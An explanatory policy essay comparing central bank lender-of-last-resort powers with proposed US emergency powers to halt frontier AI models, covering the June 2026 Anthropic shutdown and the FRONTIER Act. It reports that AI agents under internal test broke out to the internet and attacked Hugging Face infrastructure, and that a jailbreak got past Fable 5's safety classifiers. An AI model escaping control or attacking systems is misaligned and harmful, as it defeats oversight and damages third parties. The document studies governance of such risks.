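# Central bank emergency powers and after-the-fact accountability as a model for halting dangerous AI systems

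## Emergency lending, emergency halts and the problem they share

A central bank issues a country's money and serves as banker to its commercial banks. Economists call it the lender of last resort because it can lend enormous sums within hours when private lenders stop lending in a financial panic. Legislatures, auditors and courts mostly judge those loans afterwards. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed letting a public official act on much the same timing in artificial intelligence. The official could order a company to immediately stop developing, releasing or using a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models), and give the full justification later. The two powers have opposite effects on the firm, since a loan keeps it alive and a halt loses it business. But in both cases someone has to act before anyone can establish the facts, and central banks have been doing that for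 two centuries, often with poor results.

Most of the modern record comes from the Federal Reserve, the US Treasury and the European Central Bank. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. Its Board of Governors in Washington sets the rules for its loans, and its regional Reserve Banks carry them out (St. Louis Fed, *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained*, 2021). The committee that decides monetary policy has no part in this. The Fed's emergency lending beyond ordinary banks rests on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a clause dating from 1932. Loans under that clause reached $710 billion in November 2008, according to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*. Since 2010, such lending has required approval from the Secretary of the Treasury, the US finance ministry. The European Central Bank is the central bank of the countries that use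 the euro. There, the national central bank of the country concerned makes the emergency loan, called Emergency Liquidity Assistance (ELA), and the European Central Bank can restrict it.

### Short of cash, or short of assets

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw any day and lends most of the money out for months or years. This works as long as only a few depositors want cash at the same time. Once many of them doubt the bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, because only those who withdraw early are sure to get all their money back. This rush to withdraw, called a bank run, can cause a sound bank to fail.

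A bank run also spreads. Thornton, in *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802), described this among the small English country banks of the time, which issued their own banknotes. Noteholders could not easily tell a good bank from a bad one, so they accepted any bank's notes in calm times and trusted none in a panic. When one bank failed, they ran on its neighbours, and Thornton counted many "very solvent persons" among those who then had to stop payment.

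Thornton's phrase depends on the distinction between illiquid and insolvent banks, which later writing on the subject also relies on. An illiquid bank owns more than it owes but lacks the cash to pay what its customers demand today. An insolvent bank owes more than it owns, so more time to raise cash will not save it.

Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in sound loans to local businesses. It owes its depositors $92 million, which leaves $8 million in capital, the owners' stake. A rumour starts, and depositors ask for $40 million within a week. The bank pays out its $10 million in cash and needs another $30 million. Its loans are good but will not fall due for years, and in a panic buyers offer only 75 cents on the dollar. To raise $30 million, it has to sell loans worth $40 million. It now owns $50 million of loans and owes $52 million, so the run has made a solvent bank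 insolvent.

Suppose instead that businesses will never repay $15 million of those loans. This second bank's assets are really worth $85 million, against debts of $92 million, so it was insolvent before the rumour began. On the day of the run, the two banks look much the same from outside. Each has run out of cash and has a queue at the door, and each manager insists that the loans are good.

Goodhart (1999), in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*, lists as the first myth that a central bank can generally tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one. This is hard partly because there is little time, and partly because a modern bank short of cash first tries to borrow from other banks. It turns to the central bank only when they refuse, and they refuse because they already suspect it is insolvent. The central bank may know the bank's reputation and may be able to estimate quickly what its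 traded assets would sell for, but in a crisis those prices become volatile or unavailable. *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard* points out that the distinction would be unclear even with unlimited time, because whether a borrower will default is always a matter of probability.

Pure cases of illiquidity do exist. On 20 November 1985, a computer fault left the Bank of New York able to pay for the government bonds it bought but unable to collect payment for those it sold. The bank was clearly solvent, but the shortfall grew too large for any single private lender to cover, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it the money overnight. Goodhart treats this case as an exception. He also thinks some applicants are bad enough for the central bank to refuse outright. The difficulty is with the many applicants in between, whose solvency is unclear.

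### Lending freely, on good collateral, at a high rate

The standard answer comes from Thornton and, seventy years later, from Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Bagehot wrote that the purpose of lending in a panic is to "stay the panic", and he drew two rules from this. The loans should carry a very high rate of interest, and the central bank should make them "on all good banking securities, and as largely as the public ask for them". Later writers usually split the second rule to make three: lend freely, on good collateral, at a high rate. Collateral is property that the borrower pledges and the lender may keep if the borrower doesn't repay.

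Under this rule, the central bank lends the first invented bank the whole $30 million. It takes $45 million of the bank's sound loans as collateral, valuing them as a lender would in ordinary times. Even at panic prices, those loans would sell for nearly $34 million. The central bank charges 7% annual interest, or about $525,000 over three months. The bank pays every depositor who asks, sells nothing at a loss, and repays the central bank once deposits return.

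| $ million | Before the run | After a forced sale | After a central bank loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans to businesses | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 52 | 52 |
| Owed to the central bank | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Owners' capital | 8 | −2 | 8 |

Lending freely matters because news of a refusal spreads quickly. Bagehot thought that word of one sound applicant turned away would cross the London market in half an hour. In 1825 the Bank of England began by hoarding its reserve, and a minister, William Huskisson, said the country was within a day of barter. The Bank then reversed itself, lent on almost anything of value, and the panic ended. The high rate deters people who would borrow only as a precaution. Humphrey and Goodhart disagree about how high Bagehot meant it to be. Humphrey, in *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), takes him to mean a penalty rate, above what the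 market charges, so that banks try every other lender first. Goodhart searched *Lombard Street* and found no such use of the word "penalty". He thinks Bagehot meant a rate above the one that prevailed before the panic, when 6 or 7% counted as very high. Goodhart's reading fits Bagehot's text better, since in a real panic there may be no market rate to exceed.

Bagehot's demand for collateral lets a central bank lend without knowing whether the borrower is solvent, which it cannot find out by the evening. It only has to judge whether the collateral is good, and an experienced clerk can do that. But the loan can leave depositors who stay worse off. Suppose the central bank lends $30 million to the second invented bank, the one with $15 million of bad loans. If it picks its collateral well, it gets its money back. But the loan has helped the bank pay $40 million in full to the depositors who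 ran. Those who stayed bear the whole $7 million shortfall and lose about 13% of their money. If the bank had closed on the first day, all depositors would have shared the loss, and each would have lost under 8%.

Emergency lending also creates a slower problem, which economists call moral hazard. Bankers who expect rescue will take bigger risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. Thornton warned that relieving every distress that rash bankers brought on themselves "might encourage their improvidence". He wanted help to be neither so quick and generous that careless bankers escape the results of their conduct, nor so slow and thin that everyone else suffers, and he admitted that a public bank would often find this balance hard to strike. Humphrey draws the stricter lesson that the central bank should support the market as a whole and let insolvent banks fail. Goodhart replies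 that moral hazard is not always the main consideration, and that a lender dealing with individual banks cannot separate solvent banks from insolvent ones as neatly as Humphrey's version requires.

### What an emergency halt stops

An emergency halt is a binding order to suspend or restrict the training, deployment or internal use of an AI model because of urgent danger. These three targets follow the *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". An AI overseer is the official or body that holds such a power, whatever its legal form.

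Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data and computing power. It is the main part of what the bill calls development. Deployment means making the model available to outsiders, though the bill's definition excludes access that serves mainly to develop or test the model. Internal use is the company's own use of the model, such as for writing code or running experiments.

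The effect of a halt order depends on which activities it covers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference (running a finished model) and post-training (later changes to it). Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training does little about it, and the overseer has to control who runs the model and on what machines. That becomes very hard if the weights have leaked or the company has published them. A central bank does not face an equivalent difficulty, because it can always make the loan it has decided to make.

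An order that covers only deployment can also miss harm caused during internal testing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI was testing some 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) inside its own systems. The agents broke out to the internet, and about 700 of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An order covering only access for outside customers would not have applied to that test.

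A halt can be partial. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four forms: stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the technology down. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because stopping a machine is an institutional practice, which requires settling who has the authority to act, what evidence is sufficient, and whose knowledge counts in judging whether it is.

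### Deciding before the evidence is in

Most obviously, both powers must be used quickly. In May 1866 the London finance house of Overend and Gurney failed, and the Bank of England, then a privately owned company, faced the worst panic in its experience. It held £5.8 million in its banking reserve and lent £13 million in new money within a few days. The Governor told shareholders afterwards that half the reserve had gone out "before the Chancellor of the Exchequer was perhaps out of his bed". The Bank needed that minister's permission to issue more notes than the law allowed. With AI, Perez worries about catastrophic harms that happen too fast for a court or agency to build a record. In the Hugging Face case, the victim stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so an overseer acting on the first day would not have known whom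 to address.

Part of the evidence must also stay secret, at least for a while. If the public learns that a bank has taken emergency help, depositors may withdraw their money, which can defeat the loan's purpose. Bankers therefore put off asking for help. Economists call this loss of confidence stigma. To address it, Goodhart and Lastra propose in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* that penalties and publication should come only after the support has been in place for a time. In an AI halt, the sensitive material might instead be a company's trade secrets or a method for getting past a model's safeguards, which others could follow if it were published. A rescued bank wants secrecy as much as the central bank does, but a company under a halt will usually want the government to publish its reasons. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding after the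 June 2026 order that led the AI company Anthropic to take two models offline.

A full inquiry into a bank's solvency takes weeks, which is too long to wait during a run. A full finding about a dangerous model may likewise arrive after someone has used or copied it. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill therefore lets the Secretary issue a provisional order, a short halt based on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. Such an order will sometimes be wrong. Perez insists that the law must weigh the danger of stopping too much against the danger of stopping too little, much as Thornton weighed generous relief against scanty relief.

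In one respect the overseer is worse placed than the central banker, because no one has yet found a test for AI models that serves the same purpose as collateral. Bagehot's rule let central bankers judge a bank's collateral, which they could do in time, instead of its solvency, which they could not. Good collateral also means that even a mistaken loan is usually repaid with interest, whereas a company cannot recover the weeks it loses to a mistaken halt.

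### Limits set beforehand and review afterwards

Prior limits and after-the-fact review are the two ways to check a power like this. Prior limits bind the official before or during the act by setting who may decide, in what circumstances, with whose agreement and for how long. Review starts once the official has used the power, and includes disclosure, audits, legislative inquiries and lawsuits. Prior limits can prevent bad decisions but can also delay good ones. Review doesn't delay the emergency response, but it comes too late to prevent the harm and works mainly because the official knows it is coming.

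Victorian experience shows weaknesses in both. An 1844 Act limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue. The government let the Bank exceed the limit in the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, and in 1873 Bagehot wrote that the world relied on the government to do so every time. The limit still had some use because it made ministers share responsibility for the decision, but it did not restrain lending in a severe panic.

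After-the-fact review was no better. In September 1866 *The Economist* dismissed the idea of a parliamentary inquiry the following year, arguing that "Men of business have keen sensations but short memories". The public got only the Governor's speech to shareholders, four months after the panic. *The Economist* took the speech as a promise to lend in future panics, but Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank, attacked that doctrine as the most mischievous ever put forward in the banking world. Bagehot complained that nobody could say what the Bank would do next time. He wanted it to declare its policy in advance, which would calm the market and give outsiders a standard to judge it by.

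Modern legislatures and central banks have gone much further, and seven of their controls could carry over to an emergency halt. Conditions for use, a second official's consent and expiry dates bind in advance, while delayed disclosure, audit and court review come afterwards. The seventh is equal treatment, which a legislature can require in advance but outsiders can often check only when they have several cases to compare.

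## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the US government halted a frontier model for the first time, using an export control law. For 18 days the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. For the first two weeks, no customer anywhere could use them.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests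 that might help a cyberattack.

That week researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

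Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

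When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised what the letter meant, he called Lutnick, who confirmed that the goal was to take the models offline, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the government's version the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted "reluctantly" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control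 bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the firm quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

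According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the night of the shutdown, the company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

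Anthropic then used other models to repeat the work in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do that too. The company said it had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak could get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

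Anthropic has better evidence than the government about the outputs in Amazon's report, because it named the models it tested, while the government, as Perez notes, disclosed no specific finding. But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers tried. A technique that finds easy flaws might also find hard ones, and the government may have tested for that. The administration's reasons also varied. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which repairing Fable 5 could not have achieved.

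### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system and normally imposes a new requirement by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can skip both steps by sending a private "is-informed" letter to one company, which must comply at once. The bureau had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

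The letter applied inside the United States because of a rule on deemed exports, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled designs in San Francisco, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a clause of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers only some countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

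The main legal dispute is about what a user of the model actually receives. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers.
- **The model's answers.** These might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop, for example, tools for cyberattacks.
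- **Access to the running model.** Lutnick restricted this, and it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that customer. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau itself treated remote use of software as outside export control in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

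The government would most likely reply that access could give the technology away bit by bit through distillation, in which someone asks a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument would also justify restricting almost any strong model, even if no one had found a jailbreak.

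Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", while Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Even if the order was lawful, export law was poorly suited to halting the models. The letter covered deployment to foreigners and internal use by foreign staff, so American employees could lawfully have kept training and using both models. A company able to check nationality could also have kept its American customers.

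### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Lutnick that day asking him to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The first talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found Anthropic's early changes inadequate and asked for more.

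On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations on an approved list. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

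By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let government testers examine powerful new models before release, to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. It presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued earlier work, and did not say which ones Lutnick had required.

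Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. An overseer could roughly assess the first factor within hours by trying the same requests on other models. The scale is therefore the closest equivalent in this episode to the quick test that central bankers get from collateral, though someone would still have to decide what score justifies a halt.

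### Which checks applied

Lutnick's order passed few outside checks before it took effect.

| Check | June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Published reasons | None. Lutnick gave no factual basis, and the public saw the letter only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June |
| Stated duration | None. The requirement applied "until further notice" |
| Hearing beforehand | No formal hearing, only calls between officials and the company |
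| Consent of a second department | None required, according to Kessler, though a US official said the President had directed Lutnick to act |
| Notice to Congress | None on record. Members wrote to Lutnick on the basis of public accounts and talks with experts |
| Court review | Available afterwards |

The wording on duration comes from News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not the criteria for granting one. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked him for those criteria, among twelve questions in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked what technical evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, when anyone had first warned Anthropic, and who would decide whether to restore access.

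One of the members' questions was whether the department had followed the interagency process and public notice that come with the 2018 Act's clause on emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the bureau does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter.

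### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows more fully how courts handle a national-security finding against an AI company.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk",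 and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology industry group that opposes the designation, compares the results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation resting on an "empty invocation of national security". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's work after calling the company a danger. She also held that the government owed Anthropic due process before acting.

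On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority deferred to the department's assessment of national security and held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of motive. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the statute against covert sabotage and that a contractor that openly enforces its contract terms is not a saboteur. Lin's ruling remained in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

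These cases moved quickly for litigation, but too slowly to produce a ruling before a short halt ended. Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, 23 days after the designation, while the June order lasted only 18 days. Final rulings took about six months in one court and almost seven in the other, and the courts disagreed about how far to trust the official who had made the finding.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of unofficial licensing

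The shutdown order also affected companies that had received no letter. On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, the President had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models only to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was on hold a week later while the company had daily technical discussions about the release. OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable. It also did not know what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, so it could not learn from those talks what would satisfy officials.

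The day after the shutdown, one person told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." An administration official nearly agreed, saying that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The official answered complaints that the government had singled out one firm by saying that no other model had yet reached that level. At the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

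Kessler largely concedes the charge. Companies have little choice about joining a voluntary scheme if an official can respond to a refusal with a private letter that takes their product off the market. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular procedure under existing law, in which the bureau would publish the technical thresholds that concern it so that every developer could see where it stood.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wanted Congress to write standards and a defined procedure, and in July members of the House produced the FRONTIER Act.

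## Emergency halt powers in proposed and existing law

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the June shutdown, two members of the House introduced a bill that would replace the use of export law with a dedicated halt power, set out in Section 8. The bill was announced with four co-sponsors, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee, with only its introduced text, so the details of Section 8 could still change. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

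### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model here is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting later modifications. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

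- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or a user

The word "imminent" narrows the trigger less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close, even if the disaster itself is years away. A model already on sale that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk today. The bill also sets no probability threshold for "foreseeable and material". A Secretary who wanted to read the trigger broadly would have good textual grounds, though a judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

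The bill's harm threshold is a firmer limit. To halt Fable 5 over the Amazon jailbreak, the Secretary would have needed to explain how a single incident could hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Minor software flaws would probably not meet that threshold. The bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument that the flaws were already known would therefore have helped it. Its argument that rival models could find the same flaws would not have fit this exclusion, though it might have shown that the help was "publicly available" in the first place.

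The Secretary also needs to learn of the danger in order to act. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This duty covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies qualify. Smaller developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would not have to pass the reports to the Secretary, and the Secretary would not have to act on them. So even if everyone complied with the law, a smaller developer's report of a dangerous model might lead to no action.

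### How the Secretary issues an order

Every halt under Section 8 starts with a provisional order, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one against the same activity is in force. A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk is enough for a provisional order. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for a warning, the Secretary can skip it but must deliver a written explanation of why with the order. The developer must then promptly be given a chance to fix the problem.

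The order takes effect on delivery. It must identify the models, describe the circumstances that create the risk, give the preliminary basis, and set a timetable for compliance. It must also state the criteria for lifting the halt and any corrective action that would remove the danger. Without those last two items, a company has to guess what will satisfy the government, as Anthropic did in June.

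An order can also be narrow. The Secretary could close public access to a model while letting the developer's engineers use it to repair the safeguards, or ban only versions that lack a particular classifier. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers altered copies of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. Without that clause, a developer could avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

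The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but has sole authority to decide. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, with no Senate confirmation and no fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the office. The Under Secretary might supply expertise if the office is staffed, but could hardly act as a check. The bill requires a technical assessment before a full finding only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, and a provisional order requires no assessment.

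### One order through its clocks

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order and the developer waits until the last permitted day to ask for a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send four congressional committees the order and its basis |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing, on the last day allowed |
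| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is an improvement for developers, since Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence in June. But the Secretary also makes the ruling and may choose the officer who runs the hearing.

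In this example, the Secretary has only five days after the ruling to issue a final order. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing ruling, whichever comes first. A developer that applies on day 1 must receive a ruling by day 31, so the provisional order must end by day 38. Applying at once can therefore shorten the provisional order by up to a week. If the developer never applies, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11.

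A final order requires the full written finding, with its facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a model could stay offline for years if the Secretary kept making the required findings. The Secretary must lift any order, provisional or final, once the developer meets the stated criteria or the danger has passed. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

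Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it only in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing but has no deadline for a decision. The halt continues meanwhile unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge reviews whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence and does not decide the matter afresh. If the court took six months, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon case, a developer that sued on day 44 would get a judgment near the end of the first renewal.

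Few developers would ignore an order while they waited. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, so one violation lasting through an 18-day halt could cost $180 million. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. In a lawsuit to enforce a final order, the developer cannot argue that the order was invalid.

### An order that ends on day 18

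The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order has followed it. A provisional order as short as the June halt, which lasted 18 days, would end before any final order existed, so ordinary court review would never be available, either during the halt or afterwards.

The developer could still ask the Secretary for a hearing and for an end to the halt. If it requested both on day 1, the Secretary would answer the second request by day 15, but the hearing ruling might not be due until day 31. Customers would have less recourse, because only the developer can request a hearing. Legion LegalTech sued over the June order while it was still in force, which no customer could do with a provisional order under Section 8. On this one point, the bill gives less protection than the export law it would displace.

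A company might get around the bar on reviewing provisional orders in two ways, both uncertain. The bill preserves claims that Section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company arguing that a particular order was retaliation for its political views, as Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case, would have trouble bringing its claim under that wording. The bill also lets a developer sue over a restriction on these grounds that was "not taken in accordance with this section". A company might use that clause against a Secretary who skipped the required warning without explaining why. But the government would answer that the bar still applies, and the text doesn't clearly settle which clause takes precedence.

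This gap also weakens the rule that the Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If the Secretary broke that rule, the developer would again have no way to challenge the order. The Secretary could also halt a model, demand concessions unrelated to the danger, and lift the halt before a final order was due.

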